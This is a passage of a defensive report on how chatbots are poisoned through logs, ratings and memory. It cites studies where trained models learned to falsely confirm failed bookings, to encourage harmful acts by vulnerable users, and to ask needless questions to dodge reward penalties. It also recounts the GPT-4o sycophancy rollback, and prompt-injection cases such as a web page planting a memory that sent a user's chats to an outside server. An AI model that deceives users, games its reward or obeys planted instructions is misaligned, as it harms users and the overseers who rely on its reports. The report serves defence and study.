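| Defence | Abusive messages, original attack | Abusive messages, reworded attack | Trigger messages, original attack | Trigger messages, reworded attack |
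|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 89.6% | 61.6% |
| Training filter, own classifier | 5.9% | 36.7% | 0.02% | 46.6% |
| Training filter, Perspective | 10.9% | 31.0% | 0.7% | 38.7% |
| Double filter | 5.4% | 18.2% | 0% | 13.4% |
| Labels | 6.6% | 33.5% | 0% | 47.5% |

Any of these defences would seem good enough to deploy if tested only against the original attack. When the insults were reworded, the training filter prevented only about a third of the damage done through abusive messages. The reworded backdoor attack mostly failed on BlenderBot, producing at most 3.3% toxic replies under any defence, because only 16.5% of the reworded insults fooled the defenders' classifier. Weeks and colleagues expect better rewording to make the attack more effective.

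The attacker can also choose a kind of abuse that the filter's makers didn't think of. When the researchers trained a filter on insults alone, it caught 70% of DD-BART's poisoned examples, down from 97%.

The defences were tested only at 30% poisoning, which would require an attacker to take part in 300,000 of every million conversations. The tests also didn't model accounts, so none of the defences could use the fact that the same few users kept sending the abuse.

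### Replacing toxic examples instead of deleting them

Five of the six researchers behind that attack later helped to build a defence against it. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) assume that the classifier will miss some of what it should catch, and try to make more use of what it does catch.

Optimus first gives each training example to a language model whose developer has trained it to refuse abuse, and prompts it to judge whether it is safe to continue the conversation. If the model gives "no" a probability of 50% or more, Optimus marks the example as toxic. It then keeps the context but replaces the response with either a stock apology or a kind reply that another safety-trained model writes to suit the conversation. The company fine-tunes its chatbot on the repaired data.

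A last step, called direct preference optimisation, uses the toxic responses as examples of what to avoid. For each context $x$ there is now a replacement reply $y_h$ and a toxic one $y_t$. Training adjusts the chatbot $\pi$ to maximise the average of

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x)}\right)$$

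where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this step. Each fraction measures how much likelier the reply has become since then. The expression grows when the replacement gains on the toxic reply. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so the gain from pushing any one pair further apart shrinks, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the chatbot move further from the frozen copy.

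The hardest test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot and toxic replies that are difficult to recognise out of context, such as agreeing with a bigot or ignoring signs that a person is in danger. When these made up 10% of the training data, 59.6% of the chatbot's replies to similar contexts were toxic. Deleting the examples that the classifier flagged reduced this only to 44.1%. Replacing them reduced it to 7.6%, and the preference step reduced it to 3.2%, both below the 13.1% rate of an unpoisoned chatbot. With OpenAI's moderation service as the classifier, the rates were 53.0% for deletion, 19.5% for replacement and 9.7% for the preference step.

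Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated the reworded attack on DD-BART. Toxic replies to trigger messages fell from 62.2% without a defence to 15.6% with the double filter and 0.04% with Optimus. Toxic replies to abusive messages fell from 54.8% to 18.1% and 0.6%, respectively. The researchers didn't run this test on a larger chatbot.

These are the best results so far for this kind of retraining, but the paper's claim that Optimus works even when the classifier misses 85% of one category of toxicity is only partly supported. It roughly holds for prejudiced opinions and for ignoring danger, where the chatbot's overall toxicity rate stayed near the unpoisoned level. But when the classifier missed 85% of the replies that agree with abuse, the most common category, the rate was 46%. Optimus also doubles fine-tuning time, from 1.22 to 2.49 hours in one test, not counting the time needed to write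 the replacements. The same people designed the defence and the attack on DD-BART, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

### Judging the account as well as the message

Forty rude messages from the same account are much stronger evidence about the sender than one. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how much this extra evidence helps. They trained a toxicity classifier on messages that users had labelled safe or unsafe. Half the users were "helpers" who labelled correctly, and half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user.

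In one study, researchers looked for suspicious labels by dividing the data into parts, training a classifier on all but one part, and comparing its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. When they kept every label, the final classifier was wrong 31% of the time. Removing individual messages whose labels disagreed with the predictions cut the error rate to 19%. Removing all the data from users whose labels disagreed too often cut it only to 23%, because this also discarded honest labels from trolls, the users who deliberately mislabeled messages. Combining the two methods, by removing the worst users entirely and only the suspicious messages from everyone else, cut it to 12%. With perfect knowledge of which labels were lies, the error rate would have been 8%.

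They also tried a gentler method, which gives each message $x$ the score

$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(U(x) \setminus x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is how far the classifier agrees with the label on that message, and $g$ is the average agreement on the same user's other messages. The software drops messages with low scores. This method had an error rate of 15%.

None of these methods reduced the error rate against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages, word them without profanity and always label them safe. Removing whole users raised the rate from 21%, the figure with no defence, to 38%.

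Unfortunately, this case most resembles a chat log. Users don't label their messages in a log, and a company that retrains on it treats every message as a good reply, so every hostile message is in effect an unsafe message marked safe. Ju and colleagues note the same resemblance in the public conversations with BlenderBot 3. On 527 messages from those conversations, scoring the user as well as the message found trolls better than scoring the message alone, but the classifier they used had learned from other people's labels, including paid workers'. A company should likewise get its filter's training labels from people it has reason to trust, and only then use the filter to judge accounts.

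### Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a large service's size protects it from a few hundred hostile conversations among millions. The paper, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, mainly concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text.

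Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each one's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed about twenty times as many documents as the smallest.

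Souly and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is closer to retraining on logs. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and mixed the poisoned examples with different amounts of clean data. Again, whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference.

Earlier studies measured poisoned data as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish survived the later training that turns the model into a chatbot, even when only 0.001% of the pre-training text was poisoned. But they trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens, and the result doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters.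 The results of Weeks and colleagues don't show this either, because they always retrained on 60,000 examples.

Clean data almost never contain the trigger, which is probably why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Adding clean data doesn't teach the model how to respond to the trigger, so it can't counteract the poison. If this is right, the result shouldn't carry over fully to the indiscriminate attack, in which abuse follows ordinary messages. Every civil reply to an ordinary message counteracts that poison, so the share should matter more. None of these studies varied the share and the number separately for that kind of attack.

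A company cannot assume that an attack will always need 250 poisoned examples. The settings that Weeks and colleagues describe imply that 1% poisoning gave DD-BART about 240 toxic responses after a trigger, and the backdoor then worked 0.1% of the time. At 5%, or about 1,200 such responses, it worked 48.8% of the time. Anthropic cautions in its account of the larger study that the pattern may not hold for bigger models or for behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish.

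Some other differences between chat logs and web text favour the attacker. Poisoning a web page works only if a developer collects it, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than the number of pages, whereas anyone with an account can get text into the logs of a chatbot that retrains on them. Web poison must also survive later training. Zhang and colleagues found that safety training removed a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened another kind. Retraining on logs may be the last step before release, in which case no later training would weaken the poison. An attacker who sees each new version can also try again in the next cycle with whatever worked best.

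Chats also differ from web pages in ways that help the company. An attacker who poisons a web page writes the whole document, while a chat user writes short messages and doesn't control the replies between them. The poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. The company also knows which account sent each message, and when.

A company could test how many poisoned examples it takes to create a backdoor in its own chatbot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors at different rates and measure which ones survive. The company could, for example, train a test copy to mention a particular fruit after a nonsense word, using 50, 200 or 1,000 examples spread through an ordinary batch.

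### One million conversations and 200 hostile accounts

If a chatbot has a million conversations per retraining cycle, an attacker who runs 200 accounts and holds 50 poisoned conversations on each contributes 10,000, or 1% of the total. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned conversations leaves 1,000.

The 1,000 poisoned conversations left after filtering make up only 0.1% of the remaining data, but they are four times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. To get below 250, the filter alone would have to catch more than 97.5% of the poisoned conversations, and Weeks and colleagues showed how badly a filter can do once the attacker starts rewording. Doubling the chatbot's traffic would halve the poisoned share without reducing the number of poisoned conversations.

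The company's next step depends on which 1,000 conversations the filter missed. If it missed one in ten at random, each hostile account has about 45 flagged conversations out of 50. An honest account would rarely come near that, so the company can drop every account with more than, say, ten flagged conversations and remove nearly all the poison. But suppose the attacker has found a wording that always gets past the filter, and uses it on 20 of the accounts. The filter still catches 90% overall but flags nothing on those 20, so a rule based on flagged conversations leaves all 1,000 in place.

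Limiting how much each account can contribute works in both cases. If the company takes at most five conversations per account, the 200 accounts supply 1,000 conversations instead of 10,000, and the filter reduces that to about 100. The attacker can respond by opening ten times as many accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the company controls who can open them.

### The order of the defences

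Account limits should come first, because they are easy to apply and don't depend on recognising abuse. The company can also exclude accounts that are only a few days old. It will lose some conversations from its keenest users, but with a million conversations to choose from, it will still have enough. For this to work, the training data must keep an account number after the company removes names and other personal details.

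The next step is deduplication, which keeps only one copy of repeated text and counts passages that share long runs of words as copies. This limits the repetitive insults that BlenderBot's backdoor needed. It also shows when dozens of accounts have sent nearly the same message, which is a good reason to look at those accounts.

The filter then scores the remaining messages, and the company uses the scores to judge accounts as well as messages. The company can delete the flagged examples or replace them as Optimus does. Deleting is simpler and may be enough when the earlier steps have removed most of the attack.

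After filtering, people should read a sample of the remaining conversations. In the example, with 1,000 poisoned conversations left among about 991,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. At a minute each, reading 3,000 takes 50 hours. Readers will find more poisoned conversations in the same time if they concentrate on new accounts, the accounts that contribute most, and conversations that the filter nearly flagged. They should also check what the filter removed, since it may be deleting harmless conversations.

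The company then retrains a copy of the chatbot and compares it with the current version on a fixed set of messages that it never uses for training. Some of these messages should be abusive, because polite ones may not reveal an attack. With 1% of conversations poisoned, the chatbot DD-BART would have given about one toxic reply to 1,000 polite messages, which is easy to dismiss as chance. It would have given 96 toxic replies to 1,000 abusive messages, compared with six before the attack.

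Such a test is poor at finding a backdoor because the testers don't know which trigger to try. A backdoor in BlenderBot worked 99.5% of the time when triggered, but only 0.6% of the chatbot's replies to ordinary messages were toxic. Testers can look for words that appear unusually often just before flagged messages and try them on the new version, but if the attacker's messages got past the filter, there are no flagged messages to search.

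The company should keep the previous weights, along with a record of which conversations went into each version. If users report abuse, it can restore the old version quickly and then remove the hostile accounts' conversations from the log. It should also remove conversations that other people had with the poisoned chatbot, since many of those users will have sworn back at it. Otherwise, the next retraining will teach the chatbot to copy their swearing.

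## Using ratings without letting raters steer the model

Users have less control over training when a company trains on their ratings than when it trains on their chat logs. The model writes the reply, and the company uses the rating only to make such replies more or less likely. But the user chooses the prompt, and a carefully chosen prompt can produce a reply that the model would rarely give otherwise. Honest users cause a different problem, because they tend to approve of replies that please them, including some that are false or harmful.

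### From a click to a change in the weights

For each rated reply, the company's log holds the prompt $x$, the reply $y$ and the rating $f$, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. As in the last step of Optimus, the software compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to see how much likelier the reply has become:

$$r = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

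This is zero at the start, when the two copies are identical. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, put it into a loss called Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, or KTO. Training adjusts the weights to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r - z_0(x)\,]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the squeezing function from the Optimus formula, and $z_0(x)$ measures how far the model's replies to that prompt have drifted overall from the reference copy. The loss falls when a reply with a thumbs-up becomes more likely, or one with a thumbs-down becomes less likely, by more than this overall drift. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and no drift, a reply with a thumbs-up starts with a loss of 0.5, which drops to about 0.48 if the reply becomes twice as likely. The loss gives a troll's click the same weight as anyone else's.

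KTO suits a public chatbot because it needs only one rating for one reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Optimus uses, needs a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, and users rarely provide that.

### Planting a claim by rating

Hillel and colleagues asked whether a user could plant a false claim using only prompts and ratings. Their attacker writes prompts that lead the model to give the false claim in some replies and an ordinary answer in others, then rates the false ones up and the ordinary ones down. The mixture matters because the attacker can't reward a claim the model never produces, and a claim it always produces has little room to become more likely. The prompts also resemble questions that other people will later ask, so that the change carries over to the answers they get.

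An attacker can get the model to produce the claim fairly easily. GPT-5 produced the attacker's text 43% of the time, though the researchers did not then train the model.

*LLM Hypnosis* trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of which were poisoned. The rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. The table gives results from the paper's revised version, which ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists for 2026.

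| What the attacker tried to plant | Model picked it from two options | Model produced it in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | No lasting change |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No lasting change |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |
| An invented animal, using DPO | 11% | 5% |

Before training, the model picked the statement that the invented animal was real 5% of the time. The rise to 51% is large, but guessing between two options would score 50%, so the model may just have become unsure about the animal. Only the 65% score, from prompts that also included the question itself, suggests that it had come to prefer the false statement.

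The attack mostly failed on open answers, which are closer to what a chatbot does. When the model had to answer questions about the planted claims in its own words, it went back to its old answers, even with 2,000 of 5,000 ratings poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, the claims appeared in 16% of answers.

The results were different for insecure code, where the attacker rewarded programs that don't check whether they are connected to the genuine server. After only 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote such code in 60% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues suspect that strengthening something a model can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, abuse, like insecure code, should be easier to plant than the fact about the animal, since a model trained on web text has already seen plenty of abuse. But none of these experiments tried to plant offensive replies, and a model's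 safety training might make that harder.

Ordinary ratings did not cancel the poison in the news experiment. With 10,000 of them in the training data, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, roughly double the untouched model's 34%. It isn't clear how many poisoned ratings this took. An earlier version of the paper implies 1,000, while the later one gives a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean 100. Dilution probably had little effect for the same reason it has little effect on backdoors planted through chat logs. Honest ratings mostly concern other subjects, so they don't counteract the poisoned ones.

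The choice of training method may matter a good deal. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to the KTO ones, but a rate of 11% is far below 51%.

The researchers also describe the attacker as a single ordinary user, but one user could carry out the attack only if the company accepted hundreds of ratings from the same person. The experiments did not include user accounts, and a company could easily notice a user who supplied a tenth of all ratings. The researchers acknowledge that commercial products may have other safeguards too.

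### Poisoned prompts and a defence with a guarantee

Some attackers can steer a model through the prompts they submit, without rating any replies. Many companies use a reward model, trained on people's ratings, to score new replies to prompts that users have supplied. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to exploit this through the prompts. One selects prompts that draw toxic replies the reward model still scores highly, and the other adds a prefix that steers the reply. When such prompts made up 1% of the data, the language model's toxicity score rose to as much as twice its usual level whenever a chosen trigger word appeared.

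"As much as twice" describes the attacker's best result, and doubling a very low score may still leave it low. Chen and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they call such a compromise "potentially inevitable" wherever training uses people's prompts. Still, a company that guards its rating buttons also has to check which prompts go into preference training.

A mathematical defence comes from Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes preference training). Their system asks people to compare each option with a fixed reference option $m$ times. An attacker can reverse at most $C$ of those $m$ answers. If the option won a share $\bar{o}$ of its comparisons, the defence replaces that share with

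$$\bar{o} + \frac{C}{C+m}(1-\bar{o}) = \frac{m\bar{o} + C}{m + C}$$

As the right-hand side shows, this is the same as giving every option $C$ extra wins. Options with poor scores gain the most, so the system retries options that an attacker may have voted down. Yang and colleagues prove that, if $m$ is large enough compared with $C$, the system still learns to behave almost as well as possible.

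The defence's assumptions fit a chatbot badly. The company must know $C$ in advance, and each option needs many comparisons, but most chatbot replies occur once and get one rating or none. Yang and colleagues tested the defence on a simulated program moving around an 11-by-11 grid. The defended program took the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same as an undefended program that nobody attacked.

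The attack in this test was very weak. The paper's settings imply that the attacker reversed fewer than one comparison in a million. The undefended program might well have done just as well against an attack this weak, but Yang and colleagues don't report its results. The proof is more useful than the test because it shows that any such guarantee requires a limit on how many ratings an attacker can change. Without that limit, no algorithm can recover the truth. A company has to impose the limit itself, and the simplest way is to cap the number of ratings per account.

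### How many accounts an attacker needs

Suppose that an attack works once $N$ poisoned ratings reach the training set. The company accepts at most $k$ ratings from each account in a retraining cycle, and uses each accepted rating with probability $q$. On average, the attacker then needs

$$\frac{N}{kq}$$

accounts. For $N$, 200 is a reasonable figure to try, since that many ratings were enough for the insecure code.

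| Ratings accepted per account | Accounts needed if the company uses every rating | Accounts needed if it uses one in ten at random |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 40 | 400 |
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 |

Random sampling does very little without a cap. The attacker has to give 2,000 ratings instead of 200, but at 15 seconds each that takes one person a little over eight hours, and a program could do it faster. With the same sampling and a cap of five ratings per account, the attacker needs 400 accounts.

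The cap discards some honest ratings. Suppose 90,000 users each give two ratings in a cycle and 10,000 enthusiasts each give 40, or 580,000 in all. A cap of five per user leaves 230,000, which is still plenty. It also cuts the enthusiasts' share from 69% to 22%, so the ratings represent the users better.

If the company keeps the first five ratings, an attacker can give five poisoned ones and stop. If it picks five at random at the end of the cycle, an attacker who mixes 25 honest ratings with 25 poisoned ones to look normal will get only two or three poisoned ones through on average.

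An attacker can also spread poisoned ratings over several retraining cycles. With a cap of five and no sampling, ten accounts can deliver 200 over four cycles. None of these studies tested whether small batches have a cumulative effect across retrainings, so a careful company would cap the total over several months as well. The figure of 200 is also only a guess for any other model or aim. The formula is mostly useful for comparisons, because halving the cap doubles the number of accounts an attacker needs, whatever $N$ is.

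Two checks on content would make the attack even harder. The company can limit how many ratings it uses on one narrow subject, since two hundred ratings about an animal that nobody else has mentioned are suspicious even if each comes from a different account. It can also leave out ratings of replies whose wording the user supplied, because a thumbs-up for a reply that was mostly in the prompt is weak evidence of how well the model answers questions. This second check is inferred from how the attack works, not from an experiment, and it would discard some innocent ratings, such as those from people who had asked for proofreading.

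### Honest ratings that mislead

A cap does nothing about a preference that most users share, such as a preference for sycophancy (replies that tell people what they want to hear). Sycophancy was the problem with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, which added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Each change in that update had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tried it separately. Besides the new signal, the changes included fresher training data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens generally.

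The update then got through several kinds of test. It mostly did well on the standard test sets, which cover personality as well as skills such as mathematics and coding. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. The staff who tried the model by hand did not flag sycophancy either, though some disliked the model's tone and style.

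OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, with everyone else's. But training had just pushed the model towards replies that get a thumbs-up, so the new version was likely to do well in the test even if those clicks were the wrong measure.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It finished the release on a Friday, monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday had decided to act. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that on 29 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day.

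OpenAI kept ratings, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let behaviour problems stop a release even when user numbers look good. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is the right aim but much harder to measure than a click.

### Models that learn whom to please

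OpenAI could not separate the effect of the ratings from that of its other changes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings under controlled conditions, using other language models to simulate the users. They began with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, they collected conversations with the current version, labelled the best-rated and worst-rated ones, and used them to train the next version with KTO.

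One chatbot was supposed to help people book tickets, but its booking tool had stopped working. Users could not see the error and tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned one, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, where users wanted support for a harmful impulse and rewarded the chatbot for giving it, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

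Williams and colleagues accept that most people seeking therapy wouldn't reward this, so they reran the therapy experiment with only 2% of users who would. Each conversation began with background about the user that hinted at whether that person was easily led. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice. A model that tells the groups apart earns the highest reward, because treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one group or the other. The result also held when the background did not say that the user was gullible.

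The effect resembles a backdoor and is just as hard to find, though no attacker planted it. When such users made up 2% of the users in training, the model scored about the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

The remedies disappointed the researchers. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely improved the therapy chatbot's behaviour but raised its benchmark scores, which would falsely reassure a company. The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but it made the booking chatbot switch from lying about successful bookings to talking people out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

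No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers describe their set-up as unrealistic in one setting, advice about trying something harmful for the first time. Whether the result applies to commercial products depends on how far real users who reward harmful replies leave clues that a model can detect. A chatbot with a detailed memory of each user would have more clues than the short descriptions used here provide. The GPT-4o episode makes the general problem of flattery credible, but it isn't evidence that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable people.

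Paid reviewers have their own weaknesses, but they are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the person who will read its reply, so it can't tailor the reply to them.

### Letting users judge results

Cursor depends on live reactions more than any other company that has described its methods. Jackson and colleagues describe another loophole that its assistant found, besides the invalid commands. The assistant began asking clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it had not written. This was harder to recognise as a fault because a good question is often the right response to an unclear request. Cursor noticed because it was tracking how often the assistant edited code, and it changed the reward.

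Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks less likely to succeed, because real users are trying to get work done. This is convincing for programmers, who typically react within an hour of an edit and can see whether the program runs. It doesn't apply when someone gives a thumbs-up to a false booking, because they may not discover the error until they reach the airport.

Companies add another source of error when they count silence as a rating. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method. The software records a rejection if the programmer does not accept a suggestion within ten seconds, even if the programmer is still thinking about it.

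If a company has a record of the outcome, it can check a rating against that record before training on it. The kitchen shop could wait a week before counting a thumbs-up for "your refund is on its way", and discard the rating if the refund never went out. Without such a record, the company can use ratings to choose which conversations its reviewers read, and train on the reviewers' judgements. Hostile or flattered users can then influence which conversations are reviewed, but the reviewers decide what the model learns from them.

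Waiting for the outcome doesn't help with offensive output. If a user asks for a joke that demeans an ethnic group and enjoys it, the thumbs-up is sincere and the user got what he wanted, but the people the joke demeans had no chance to rate it. The company should therefore judge offensiveness separately and discard a thumbs-up on any reply it finds offensive, however many users liked it.

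## Protecting memory and weights that change during use

A company that retrains its chatbot on logs or ratings can inspect them before they affect anyone. But a chatbot with memory can write a note about a user in one conversation and reread it in another an hour later, usually before anyone at the company has seen it. Researchers have also built chatbots whose weights change after every message. With either design, a hostile message can take effect almost immediately.

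### How a chatbot writes and rereads notes

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, describes the process in two equations. Let $M_t$ be the contents of memory after session $t$, starting from an empty memory $M_0$. When a session ends, the software computes

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the record of the session, including any web pages or files the model read. $U$ stands for everything the software does to turn that record into notes, such as extracting facts and merging them with older ones. At the start of a session, the software uses the user's message $x_t$ to select notes from the memory that the previous session left:

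$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

It adds the selected notes $c_t$ to the context.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise a web page about deposits, and the page contains a planted claim that this user enjoys being insulted. If the software saves the claim as a note, closing the conversation won't remove it, because the software computes each version of the memory from the previous one. If the note makes the chatbot answer the next question rudely, that answer goes into the new session's record, and the software may use it to write a second note saying that the user likes sarcasm. Deleting the first note doesn't remove the second.

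*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of writing notes. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model calls a memory tool during the conversation. In other products, a separate program, such as Mem0, observes the conversation and decides what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues consider the separate program harder to defend because it works in the background and has already taken in the hostile text by the time it runs. But a background program has time to check a note before saving it, if the company builds in that step.

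### Notes that strangers plant

Users can tell a chatbot false things about themselves, but this mostly affects their own conversations. In the more serious attacks, known as prompt injection, someone else writes a page, file or email that the user asks the chatbot to read, and the model wrongly treats the text as instructions.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon found that he could write to it through outside text. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* quotes a press account of how he made ChatGPT remember that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix.

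According to Rehberger's timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he reported the false memories in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. In June he sent a demonstration in which a web page planted a note in ChatGPT's memory. The note made the Mac app send everything the user typed and every reply to an outside server, in that conversation and all later ones. In September OpenAI blocked the route the data took out of the app, but web pages could still plant notes.

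A false note that a stranger plants on purpose is a security failure under Lin and colleagues' definitions, even if the note is silly, so OpenAI's first classification was a mistake. The June demonstration showed how an attacker could use the same weakness to plant a more harmful note. The problem persisted after the fix. In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware demonstrated that a shared file could plant instructions that ChatGPT then carried out before answering each question.

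Ordinary businesses have also tried planting notes in assistants' memory. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in industries including health and finance. Microsoft's researchers found them over 60 days in links to AI assistants in email traffic. Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Website owners could get ready-made tools for adding such buttons.

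Microsoft counted attempts, so its count doesn't show how many assistants obeyed. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. Rehberger wanted to expose a flaw, but these companies stood to gain customers, so they have a reason to keep trying after one method fails.

None of these cases involved offensive output, but a note that a user likes ethnic jokes would look much like a note that the user likes short answers.

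### How often planted notes work in experiments

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the attack in three steps, because a planted note has no effect unless the software saves it, the software retrieves it in a later conversation, and the model acts on it. Each of their 700 test cases paired a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of program code, with a planted note. Five hundred of the notes concerned the conversation, such as the chatbot's persona or the user's supposed beliefs, and 200 concerned actions the chatbot might take with tools.

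OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the planted notes, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 saved 95%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 notes about actions. This large difference suggests that developers can do a lot to stop a model from saving planted notes, though Claude's low figure came from one attack and a different attack might succeed more often.

When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of the conversation tests, depending on the model. For actions closely related to the planted note, it succeeded in up to 66%. These figures are more useful than the paper's 60–89% range, which its abstract and introduction define differently. They still overstate the risk to an ordinary user, because the researchers designed the later conversations to test the planted note, and a note would affect few conversations on unrelated subjects.

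Saving fewer notes only partly protects a chatbot. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents (chatbots that carry out tasks with tools) were easier to exploit when they wrote and retrieved notes more aggressively. But *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that works even when the software keeps only selected facts from a conversation.

### Defending stored notes

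Researchers have worked much more on attacking memory than on defending it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls dedicated work on defences limited, and Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory attacks. This may be because a planted preference need not look like an instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some methods reduced the number of planted notes, but the protection was brittle when they changed the model or let the attacker adapt. The case for the defences below therefore rests mostly on how the attacks work.

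The company can start by recording where each note in the chatbot's memory came from. The record should include the text the note is based on, the date, and whether the user typed that text or the model read it in a file, web page or email. The software can then avoid saving a web page's claims about a user as facts. It has to keep track of the source even when the model paraphrases the page, or the claim will reappear in the chatbot's own reply and seem harmless. A simple rule is to treat as suspect any note the chatbot writes after reading outside text in the same conversation.

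The links that Microsoft found put a company's words into the box where the user normally types, so a carelessly designed version of this record would list the user as the author. The software needs a separate label for text that arrived through a link.

The software can ask the user about suspect notes. For example, it could ask, "Remember this event-planning firm as your main source? This request came from a link on the firm's website." Most people could answer that sensibly. But if the software asks about every note, people will start clicking yes without reading. It should ask only about notes that came from outside text or that would affect what the chatbot recommends or does with tools.

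Separating users' memories is the most effective way to limit the damage. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested agents that handled online shopping, patient records and general questions, and kept one memory for all users. The attacker could only send messages like any other user, but the agents saved 98.2% of the malicious records, and 76.8% of the attacks then succeeded against another user's request. In the medical example, a request for one patient's prescription led the agent to look up a different patient's.

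If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would have poisoned only his own. ChatGPT's setting for improving the model for everyone is a poor example of the shared memory that Dong and colleagues argue is common, because it lets OpenAI train on a user's content and doesn't put one user's notes into another's conversations. They are right that separate memories don't protect a user whose account an attacker has hijacked. If a company wants all users to benefit from something one of them said, an employee can approve it first, as with the kitchen shop's search terms.

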